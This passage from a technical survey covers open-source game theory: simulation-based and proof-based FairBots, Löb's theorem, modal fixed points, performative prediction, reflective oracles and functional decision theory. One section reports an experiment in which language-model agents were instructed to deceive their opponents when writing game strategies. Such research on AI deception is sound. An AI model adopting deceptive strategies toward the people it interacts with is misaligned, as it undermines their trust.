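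Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents the same device, which refuses each request with a small probability such as 1 per cent. An agent that has seen ten nested simulations could be real or part of the eleventh. Only the real agents' actions count for payoffs, but any agent's actions may influence what the real agents do. They prove that this situation is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, with the deepest simulation as the first round. Agents can sustain cooperation by cooperating until they see a defection in any simulation and defecting from then on. With payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, the usual repeated-game calculation shows that this is an equilibrium if the refusal probability is at most 1/2, the same bound as for FairBot's ε. The less attractive equilibria of the repeated game also carry over. For example, one agent can demand the right to defect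 unpunished whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10.

### Language models that read each other's programs

In practice, it has been hard to write programs that make use of each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received their opponents' source code. The three highest-placed entries ignored it and played at random. Language models can now write and read such programs, and two recent experiments test what happens when they do.

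Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can predict what a program will do. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and class names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled all the names in the code. Models did worse on strategies that make random choices.

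In the main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten rounds, and each program received the other's source code as input. After each match, each agent saw its opponent's last program and rewrote its own. Each run had ten matches, and each pairing had ten runs. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

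All three types earned most when paired with the agents told not to deceive. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. The researchers then simulated a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both a fully non-deceptive population and a fully deceptive one were stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

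The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, mostly turning into variants of tit for tat. The ten rounds explain much of this, because a program that can see the opponent's last move does not need to simulate it, and the loop between the two programs becomes an ordinary sequence of events. One deceptive agent in the coin game wrote a program that simulated its opponent's reply before moving, but it simulated a simple greedy player one move ahead instead of the opponent's actual code, so no regress could start. The experiment is good evidence that models can write and read conditional strategies, but little evidence of how they would handle mutual simulation in a single round.

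Glass's experiment comes closer to that case, although its strategies are short English texts instead of programs. One player decides whether to split a sum equally or take all of it, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, makes the decision by reading both players' strategies and applying the first player's. One strategy, Mirror, is to share if and only if the other player would share with it. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent, as for two copiers, and Glass notes that unwinding the rule any finite number of times doesn't determine which occurs. The model decided that Mirror would share with itself. In the tournament of nine strategies, Mirror shared with every strategy except the one that always takes, and finished with the highest score. Mirror has no default or stopping probability, so the model's reading of the text determined the outcome, as ε and the default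 do in FairBot.

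## Two programs that look for proofs about each other

The simulation-based FairBot needs a random stopping rule, because two programs that run each other would otherwise never finish. A program can also prove what its opponent will do without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) studies a FairBot that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

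The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, which are strong enough to describe computations. If PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit this FairBot, because it cooperates only when the opponent does. We first assume that the search has no length limit. This makes FairBot an idealised rule, since a real program would search forever if no proof existed.

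FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof that the other cooperates. Both find one, which is surprising because neither cooperates by default. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

### Löb's theorem

Let □A be the arithmetical sentence "PA has a proof of A". In this section ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, not for an undefined output, and ⊤ stands for a trivial truth such as 0 = 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three facts about □:

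- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- PA proves □A → □□A.

If PA is consistent, it does not prove □A → A for every A, although every instance is true if PA proves only truths. For example, □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem generalises this result and states that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. Martin Löb found it in answer to Leon Henkin's 1952 question of whether PA proves a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. PA proves □A → A for such a sentence, so the answer is yes.

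To prove the theorem, suppose that PA proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence S such that PA proves S ↔ (□S → A).

1. From S → (□S → A), the first two facts give □S → (□□S → □A).
2. The third fact gives □S → □□S, so PA proves □S → □A.
3. By assumption PA proves □A → A, so it proves □S → A.
4. This is equivalent to S, so PA proves S, and therefore □S.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give A.

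Let p be "program A cooperates with program B" and q be "B cooperates with A". If both are FairBots, PA proves p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p, because that is how they are coded. A proof of "p and q" would give a proof of each, so PA proves □(p and q) → (□p and □q), and therefore □(p and q) → (p and q). By Löb's theorem, PA proves "p and q". Both searches find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

Two FairBots do not both defect, although that outcome looks just as consistent, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, reverse this in a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. By the same argument, two CUPODs defect against each other. A default therefore has the opposite effect in proof search from its effect in simulation, where two FairBots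 with a default of cooperation both cooperate.

### One solution when every variable is inside a box

The copying agents' equations, p = q and q = p, have two solutions, but the FairBots' equations, p = □q and q = □p, have only one. This uniqueness is an instance of the modal fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975.

The theorem concerns formulas built from □, the usual logical connectives, ⊤, ⊥ and sentence variables. If p occurs in a formula A(p) only inside a □, then some formula B without p satisfies B ↔ A(B), and any other solution is provably equivalent to B. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* notes that the theorem extends to several equations. Barasz and colleagues extend uniqueness to all sentences of arithmetic, which matters because "this program cooperates" is a long arithmetical sentence rather than a modal formula.

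Computing truth values at ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the solution. Connectives such as "not" apply at each rank separately. □A is true at a rank if A is true at every lower rank, so every □A is true at rank 0, which has no lower ranks. This procedure comes from the possible-worlds semantics of provability logic. PA proves a formula without variables exactly when it is true at every rank. If PA proves only truths, the formula's actual truth value is its value at all sufficiently high ranks.

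For the FairBots, p and q are both true at rank 0. At rank 1 each is true because the other was true at rank 0, and the same holds at every later rank. So p and q are both equivalent to ⊤.

The equation p = □¬p, in which a sentence is equivalent to the provability of its own negation, has a different solution. At rank 0, p is true. At any higher rank, p is true only if ¬p is true at every lower rank. Since ¬p is false at rank 0, p is false at every rank above 0. The sentence □⊥ is also true at rank 0 and false at every other rank, so p is equivalent to □⊥, the claim that PA is inconsistent. In fact p is false, though PA cannot prove that.

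This equation arises when FairBot plays a program B that does the opposite of what FairBot does, so that p = □q and q = ¬p. The table gives the values for this match and three others. These calculations apply the method and are not from the papers, but the outcomes in the first and last rows agree with the results above.

| Match (A against B) | Equations | p at ranks 0, 1, 2, … | q at ranks 0, 1, 2, … | Outcome |
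|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, FairBot | p = □q, q = □p | T, T, T, … | T, T, T, … | both cooperate |
| FairBot, defiant program | p = □q, q = ¬p | T, F, F, … | F, T, T, … | A defects, B cooperates |
| FairBot, CUPOD | p = □q, q = ¬□¬p | T, F, F, … | F, T, T, … | A defects, B cooperates |
| CUPOD, CUPOD | p = ¬□¬q, q = ¬□¬p | F, F, F, … | F, F, F, … | both defect |

The second row would have no solution if p = □q were replaced with p = q. With the box, it has one because a sentence can be true without being provable. The defiant program cooperates, but its cooperation is equivalent to the consistency of PA, so FairBot never finds a proof of it and gets 3 by defecting.

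Barasz and colleagues use equations of this kind to define a class of programs called modal agents, which choose their actions by looking for proofs about what their opponent does against them and against certain simpler programs. How two modal agents act against each other depends only on their formulas, so FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. Tennenholtz's program, which compares its opponent's text with its own, is not a modal agent, because its response can change when the opponent's text changes but the opponent's behaviour does not.

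### Intervening on one of the programs

The following argument is not in the papers. If every variable in a system of any number of equations occurs only inside a □, we can replace one variable's equation by setting that variable to ⊤ or ⊥. The constant contains no variables, and the variables in the other equations are still inside boxes. The fixed-point theorem therefore still applies, so the new system has exactly one solution up to provable equivalence. The same holds if we fix several variables. In this respect these systems resemble simple models, in which every perfect intervention leaves exactly one solution.

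These programs are more robust than simple models under soft interventions. Replacing an equation with any other formula that keeps its variables inside boxes still leaves exactly one solution. One box in each loop is enough. If A is a FairBot and B copies A, the equations p = □q and q = p reduce to p = □p, and both cooperate. An intervention that makes A copy B removes the only box from the loop, and the resulting equations p = q and q = p have two solutions. If B is defiant and does the opposite of A, the same intervention leaves no solution.

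The surgery assumes that the other programs can prove what A does. A constant has the same truth value at every rank, so setting p to ⊥ makes A's defection provable in PA as well as true. For two FairBots, do(p = ⊥) gives q = □⊥, so B defects, and do(p = ⊤) gives q = □⊤, so B cooperates. As with simulation, this model is right only if B receives A's new text.

Suppose instead that A's player submits a program whose cooperation is true but unprovable, so that p = ¬□⊥. Then q = □¬□⊥, which is true at rank 0 and false from rank 1 on. B defects, although A cooperates here as it does under do(p = ⊤). In a causal model with only the values "cooperates" and "defects", these two changes to A would be the same intervention, so the model could not give B's different responses to them.

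If someone changes only A's final move, B still cooperates. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers two FairBots on separate computers that print their moves at the same time. Neither printed move affects the other, so causal decision theory seems to favour printing D. Critch replies that no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it, since that outcome is logically incoherent. The reply is correct for a move the program itself computes, because FairBot's proof is about that computation, but it does not cover a move that someone alters afterwards.

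### Which axioms the programs use

The outcome of a match can depend on the proof system. Like the simulation-based version, this FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect against one instead. PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

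The extra check against DefectBot is necessary. Suppose a modal agent checks only how its opponent acts toward it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent, so the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from an unconditional cooperator and must cooperate with both.

PrudentBot uses PA for its first proof and a stronger system, PA+1, for its second. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. When two PrudentBots meet, each has to prove that the other defects against DefectBot. This proof has to assume that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PrudentBot would then cooperate with DefectBot. If both checks used PA, the second would fail and two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

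The two programs can cooperate without using the same axioms, as long as both systems can prove everything in some common system in which the argument from Löb's theorem works. Barasz and colleagues mention a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and it still cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA+1. But false axioms make a FairBot exploitable. An opponent could search for a contradiction in PA and cooperate only if it found one. The FairBot with the false axiom would prove that this opponent cooperates, and so would cooperate with it, but the opponent would find no contradiction and would defect.

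Adding a true condition to a program can prevent cooperation. WaitFairBot, another program in the paper, comes in versions that wait longer and longer before accepting a proof. The simplest version cooperates if PA is consistent and its opponent provably cooperates, so w = ¬□⊥ ∧ □p. Against FairBot, w is false at rank 0, so p is false from rank 1 on, and w is false from rank 2 on. Both programs therefore defect, even though PA is consistent.

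### Searches with a length limit

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Let □ₖA mean that A has a proof of at most k characters, and let FairBotₖ cooperate if it finds such a proof that its opponent cooperates. Because of this limit, FairBotₖ always halts. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists tried to predict what two FairBotₖs do against each other, and all of them either got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. Most expected both searches to reach the limit without finding a proof.

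Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on the limit k. Suppose the proof system can prove, for all k at once, that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), where f is a computable function that grows fast enough. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For efficient proof systems, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

The logarithm appears because writing down the number k takes about log k digits. The proof that covers all large k has a fixed length, and turning it into a proof about one particular k requires writing k down. A billion has only ten digits, so for large k the resulting proof fits easily within k characters. Taking f(k) = k and letting p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ" gives mutual cooperation for every sufficiently large k. Critch proves the same for different programs with different search limits, as long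 as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and each searches long enough to allow for the length of the other's code.

When the proof limit is below the threshold, the program takes its default action. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CUPOD with a limit of 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot, because even the obvious fact that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 characters to prove. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

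Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot with a length limit plays CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, as in the table, but they could not prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves this for one specific proof system, whatever the limit. The system's axioms treat the symbols for cooperating and defecting symmetrically, so swapping the two in any proof gives another proof of the same length. Swapping them in FairBot's code gives CUPOD, so the two programs' searches succeed or fail together and the programs choose opposite actions. FairBot must be the one that defects, because otherwise CUPOD would be exploiting it.

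The paper also corrects an example that Critch and colleagues had marked as easy. A program called DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It defects against an unconditional cooperator, although Critch and colleagues wrote that it cooperates. Because this opponent never defects, the sentence is equivalent to "I do not cooperate". If d stands for DIMCID's defection, then d = □d, and d is provable by Löb's theorem. DIMCID defects because it proves that it will not cooperate, which makes the conditional true.

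The main practical obstacle is that checking every possible text in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order, so two programs that try the proof of mutual cooperation first would finish in a fraction of a second. But that proof depends on the details of both programs, so the quickest searches work only for a narrow range of opponents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that writes such proofs in Lean for pairs of programs.

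*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* gives a shorter proof of cooperation. By James Payor's lemma, if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Since x → (□x → x) is always true, PA proves □x → □(□x → x), and with the assumption this gives □x → x. PA therefore proves □(□x → x), and the assumption then gives x. Now let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let each program cooperate if it can prove □x → x. The lemma then shows that everyone cooperates, with a proof of about 6 lines instead of the 18 or so needed when one first proves Löb's theorem.

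No one has shown that the modal fixed-point theorem holds for limited searches in general. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to hold with suitable limits, but Critch and colleagues regard this as unsettled for PrudentBot and other modal agents beyond the simplest ones. Part of the difficulty is proving that a search failed. One can prove that no proof of length k exists by checking every text of that length, but the resulting proof may be far longer than k, so another program with the same limit may not find it.

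## Forecasts and oracles that answer with probabilities

A defiant program makes every yes-or-no prediction it sees come out wrong. A numerical forecast, such as a vote share or a probability, can also take values between 0 and 1. If people react against both high and low forecasts, some forecast in the middle may come true.

### An election forecast that changes the vote

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because people would act on a published forecast and so change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered this argument in a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon answered it in a paper on elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which influence nobody, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner,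 2023) describes both papers.

Suppose a candidate's vote share is V = f(P), where P is the forecast that pollsters publish. Publishing x is the intervention do(P = x), which always has exactly one result, V = f(x). The forecast comes true only if P = V also holds, so x must be a fixed point of f.

If f is continuous, such a forecast always exists. Let g(x) = f(x) − x. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so g(0) cannot be negative and g(1) cannot be positive. Since g is also continuous, it must equal zero at some x between 0 and 1 inclusive, and there f(x) = x.

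With three candidates, the possible results form a triangle, because the shares add up to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers this case. It states that every continuous function that maps a closed, bounded and convex set in finitely many dimensions to itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The theorem requires convexity because a ring, which is not convex, can be rotated a quarter turn, and this moves every point on it.

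Suppose some supporters stay home when their candidate looks safe, so that f(x) = 0.8 − 0.5x. Solving x = 0.8 − 0.5x gives x = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533. Pollsters who do not know f might instead publish each result as the next forecast. Starting from 0, they get 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, and the distance from 0.533 halves each time.

The table compares this reaction with three others. These examples are not from the papers.

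| Share f(x) after forecast x | Forecasts that come true | Publishing each result as the next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 − 0.5x | 0.533 | converges to 0.533 |
| 1 − x | 0.5 | alternates between x and 1 − x |
| 3x² − 2x³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 | goes to 0 from below 0.5 and to 1 from above |
| 0.6 if x < 0.5, otherwise 0.4 | none | alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 |

If the reaction to a forecast is continuous, an accurate forecast exists, but there may be several, and repeated forecasting may not find one. A contraction is a function that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some fixed κ < 1, as the household model's equations do. If the reaction is a contraction, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is exactly one accurate forecast and that repeated forecasting converges to it. The first reaction is a contraction with κ = 0.5.

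Replacing one continuous reaction with another always leaves at least one accurate forecast, but it can change how many there are. In the third row, voters join whichever side is ahead. If bad weather reduces every share in that row by a fifth, so that f(x) = 0.8·(3x² − 2x³), the only accurate forecast left is 0. Before the intervention, a forecast that the candidate would win every vote was also accurate. Afterwards, repeated forecasting drives the share to 0 from any start.

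The theorem does not determine how voters react, and researchers still dispute whether leaders usually gain or lose support, according to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a candidate whose supporters stay at home when victory looks certain. If the chance of winning would be p without a forecast, publishing x changes it to ψ·0.5 + (1 − ψ)·p, where ψ = 4(x − 0.5)². For p = 0.9, publishing 0.9 lowers the chance to 0.644. The forecast that equals the resulting chance is about 0.777, so an accurate public forecast can differ considerably from an accurate private one.

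If reactions are continuous apart from rounding to the nearest vote, the fixed point is wrong by at most half a vote. That largely answers critics who object that reactions cannot be continuous because votes come in whole numbers. Reactions that jump are a more serious problem, and *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Richard Henshel's conclusion that real reactions are rarely continuous enough for the theorem to apply. Large electorates are less exposed to this objection than single agents because the total changes in small steps if every voter switches at a different threshold, whereas one voter who does the opposite of the forecast is a defiant program.

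### Retraining a model on data it has changed

Machine-learning models often influence the data on which their developers later retrain them. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the study of this loop with *Performative Prediction*. Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution under the intervention that sets the parameters to θ.

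Retraining finds the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ), where loss is a measure of error. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, so stable models are the fixed points of retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions:

- The data are ε-sensitive: changing the parameters by a distance d moves the distribution by at most ε·d.
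- The loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex. Roughly, its slope changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data, and it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ.
- ε < γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1, so retraining is a contraction. For the squared error (y − θ)², β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The first election example has ε = 0.5, so it meets this condition.

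None of the conditions can simply be dropped. Suppose the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, its loss is βyθ, and the outcome is y = εθ. The only stable model is 0, but retraining from any other start alternates between 1 and −1, however small ε is, because the loss is linear in θ.

A stable model does not always have the lowest error on the data it produces. In another of their examples, a feature X is 1 or −1, the model predicts an event with probability 1/2 + θX, and the event then occurs with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. With μ = ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives θ = 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and converges to the stable model at θ = 0.25. When X = 1, this model predicts 75 per cent and the event occurs 75 per cent of the time. The model with the lowest error has θ = 1/3. When X = 1, it predicts 83 per cent and the event occurs 77 per cent of the time. Its predicted probability is less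 accurate, but its influence makes the event more predictable, so its average squared error is 0.183 instead of 0.188.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding an approximately stable model becomes PPAD-complete when the reaction is strong enough to make εβ/γ even slightly greater than 1. The problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. This holds even for squared error and linear reactions. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, since with one parameter and a continuous reaction, a fixed point can easily be found by repeatedly halving the interval.

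Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the condition in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by choosing models at random. Their result holds for any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If a forecaster picks at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however people react. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

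This covers reactions that jump. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and data from Wisconsin show that graduation rates jump at the cutoff. Suppose, more simply, that an event occurs if the forecast is at most 1/2 and not otherwise. No single forecast is stable. A forecaster who starts at 1/2 and then always publishes the average of past outcomes publishes 1/2, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on. (Farina and Perdomo's formula puts these forecasts at or just below 1/2, but their rule puts them at or just above it.) The event occurs half the time, so no fixed forecast would have done much better than this mixture. But the event occurs every time the forecast is exactly 1/2 and never when it is higher, so anyone who knows the reaction can predict the outcome as soon as the forecast is published.

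Calibration has a similar weakness. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other forecast value. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster that randomizes can efficiently achieve approximate calibration however people react, as judged by tests that vary continuously with the forecast. It also shows that a calibrated forecaster can have the largest error possible. In the copying case, for example, an event always occurs with exactly the forecast probability, so every forecast is calibrated. Yet a constant forecast of 1/2 has an average squared error of 1/4, compared with zero for a constant forecast of 1.

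*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends the theory to language models trained on text written by earlier models. Several groups have found that repeating this training can make models lose part of the original distribution, which is called model collapse.

### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

In computability theory, an oracle is a device that programs can consult, however it finds its answers. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program M, which may also flip coins, and a rational number p. For a program that halts with output 0 or 1, the answer O(M, p) must satisfy these rules:

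- O(M, p) = 1 if M returns 1 with probability greater than p.
- O(M, p) = 0 if M returns 1 with probability less than p.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

The oracle O makes a new random draw for each call. The rules for its answers are circular because M's behaviour may depend on O. An oracle is reflective if its answers satisfy all the rules at once.

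Let M be a defiant program that returns 1 − O(M, 1/2). If M returned 1 with probability greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, and M would always return 0. If M returned 1 with probability less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, and M would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so M must return 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which requires the oracle to answer 1 half the time. Grounded simulation only approaches this value as its stopping probability shrinks to 0.

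The copying program M returns the oracle's answer to the query O(M, 1/2). If the oracle always answers 1, M always returns 1, so the answer is correct. If it always answers 0, M always returns 0, and the answer is again correct. If it answers 1 half the time, M returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that threshold the oracle may answer randomly. No other probability of answering 1 is consistent. The next table applies the same calculation to other programs, which are not in the paper.

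| What M returns | Possible probabilities that M returns 1 |
|---|---|
| O(M, 1/2) | 0, 1/2 and 1 |
| 1 − O(M, 1/2) | 1/2 |
| 1 − O(M, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| The opposite of the majority of 101 calls to O(M, 1/2) | 1/2 |
| 1, with a probability equal to its estimate of its own probability | any |

The third row shows that the answer 1/2 comes from the question the program asks, not from defiance. In the last row, the program estimates its probability of returning 1 by asking about 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. It asks only as many questions as it needs to compare the estimate with a random number. Any probability is then consistent, as in the equation p = p.

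### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to rules that allow several values. Suppose a rule F assigns to each point x of a closed, bounded and convex set S a non-empty convex subset F(x) of S. Suppose also that F has a closed graph, meaning that if the points xₙ approach x, the points yₙ approach y, and each yₙ is in F(xₙ), then y is in F(x). Then some point x of S is in F(x).

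For the defiant program, let r be the probability that it returns 1 and q the probability that the oracle answers 1. The program requires r = 1 − q. The oracle requires q = 0 if r < 1/2 and q = 1 if r > 1/2. If q had to be 0 or 1 at r = 1/2, the oracle's graph would have a gap there, and the line r = 1 − q would pass through it without meeting the graph. Allowing any q between 0 and 1 at r = 1/2 replaces the non-convex set {0, 1} with a convex interval. This fills the gap with a vertical line, and the two graphs cross at r = q = 1/2.

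The full proof does this for all programs together. It assigns a number query(M, p) to every question and a number eval(M) to every program, including programs stopped partway through a run. The numbers must satisfy these conditions:

1. If eval(M) > p, query(M, p) is 1, and if eval(M) < p, it is 0. If they are equal, it can be anything from 0 to 1.
2. If M halts and returns 0 or 1, eval(M) is that output.
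3. If M's next step is an ordinary computation, eval(M) equals the value of the program after that step.
4. If M's next step is a coin flip or a call to the oracle, eval(M) is the average of the values after the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

Each condition allows either one value or a whole interval, so the allowed sets are convex. There are infinitely many programs, so Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of the theorem.

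These conditions also assign a value to programs that run forever. They only require the value to be the same at every step, so any number satisfies them. When two copiers run each other, the least fixed point leaves both outputs undefined, but a reflective oracle must still answer questions about them.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove a stronger result. Whichever answers someone fixes in advance, even wrongly, the oracle can still answer the remaining questions consistently. In the terms of structural causal models, the system of answers is solvable with respect to every subset, so an intervention that fixes some of the answers always leaves at least one solution. The copying program shows that the system is not uniquely solvable.

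### Players who consult the same oracle

A player in a game can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. If the payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the two actions have expected payoffs u₀ and u₁, the player writes a program E that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the player plays O(E, 1/2). E samples the payoffs by running the other players' programs. Each of these makes only one call to the oracle and then stops, so E does not fall into an endless regress.

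Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers these questions correctly. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the game has a reflective oracle that produces it.

If two drivers get 1 for choosing the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, each driver's E returns 1 with the probability that the other driver chooses side 1, so both drivers are copying agents. There are three solutions. Both choose side 0, both choose side 1, or each chooses either side with equal probability, in which case they pick different sides half the time. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the first copies and the second defies. The only solution is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

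In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, where action 1 is cooperation, E returns 1 with probability 1/3 whatever the opponent does, so both players defect even if their programs are identical. The oracle gives them accurate probabilities, but they use causal decision theory, so they do not cooperate as two FairBots would.

### What the oracle costs to compute

No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, because another program could estimate the probability of each answer the oracle would give about that program's own output, then return the opposite of the more likely answer. It could do this without making any random choices, so randomising the oracle's answers would not help.

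Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce an endless sequence of estimates that approaches each answer's probability. Nobody can tell in general how close the current estimate is. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extend the proof to programs with more than two outputs. They also note that not all reflective oracles are limit-computable. The values of programs that never halt are arbitrary, so they can encode any probability distribution.

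The main result of Wyeth and colleagues concerns players who learn about one another. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each one's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning roughly that they give some probability to what the others actually do. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Wyeth and colleagues use all the strategies that programs can compute with the help of one reflective oracle, which include every computable strategy and the best responses. In matching pennies, for example, players who care mostly about the current round eventually choose almost at random.

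John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet several reasonable conditions at once. One of them, called purity, requires that for every random strategy there is a deterministic one that takes only actions that the random strategy gives at least some fixed probability. The oracle's class does not meet this condition because it includes a defiant strategy. At step t, this strategy asks the oracle what the t-th program in a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy is on the list, so each one eventually takes an action that the defiant strategy never takes at that step.

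A single agent can also use the oracle to predict itself. Wyeth and colleagues construct an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning ahead, and chooses the best current action given those predictions. With a reflective oracle, the agent's own strategy is among those it considers possible.

### A prediction that is right only on average

Randomising guarantees a solution but not a unique one. The definition gives no reason to prefer any of the copying program's three values, and players who rely on different oracles may expect different equilibria. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require all the players to share one oracle, which they concede is hard to justify. They suggest that this requirement may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They leave open to what extent reflective oracles are the only solution to the grain-of-truth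 problem.

An agent can also react to the oracle's answer instead of its probability. Suppose a predictor puts a million dollars in the transparent box if O(M, 1/2) = 1, and the agent M sees the box and does the opposite of what was predicted. M takes one box half the time, as the oracle's rules require, but the prediction is wrong every time. The equation P = A therefore never holds, and the oracle satisfies only a weaker condition on probabilities. If the oracle answers 1 with probability 1/2 for an agent that copies the prediction, that agent also takes one box half the time, but the prediction about it is always right. Both agents get 500,500 dollars on average. If the agent consults the oracle separately instead of looking at the box, the two answers are independent, and the prediction is right half the time for either agent.

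The predictor could announce the probability that the agent takes one box instead of a single answer. But if the agent takes one box when the announced probability is at most 1/2 and both boxes otherwise, no announcement is accurate. An accurate announcement is guaranteed to exist only if agents respond to it continuously. The oracle avoids this problem because its answers never reveal a probability exactly. An agent can narrow the range by asking about different values, but if it asks about the exact value, the answer may be random.

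## Cutting the decision node in functional decision theory

A reflective oracle gives every loop a solution by requiring predictions to be right only on average. Functional decision theory leaves the prediction as it is and instead removes the equation that determines the agent's choice.

### The rule

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure instead of its physical act. Let M be the agent's model of the world, made up of a probability distribution and a graph. Let x be what the agent has observed and V its payoff. One node of the graph, D, stands for the output of the procedure FDT when it runs on M and x. The rule is

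FDT(M, x) = the action a that maximises E[V | do(D = a)].

Causal decision theory uses the same formula with the physical act A in place of D. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), an early version of a 2020 journal article, gives the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

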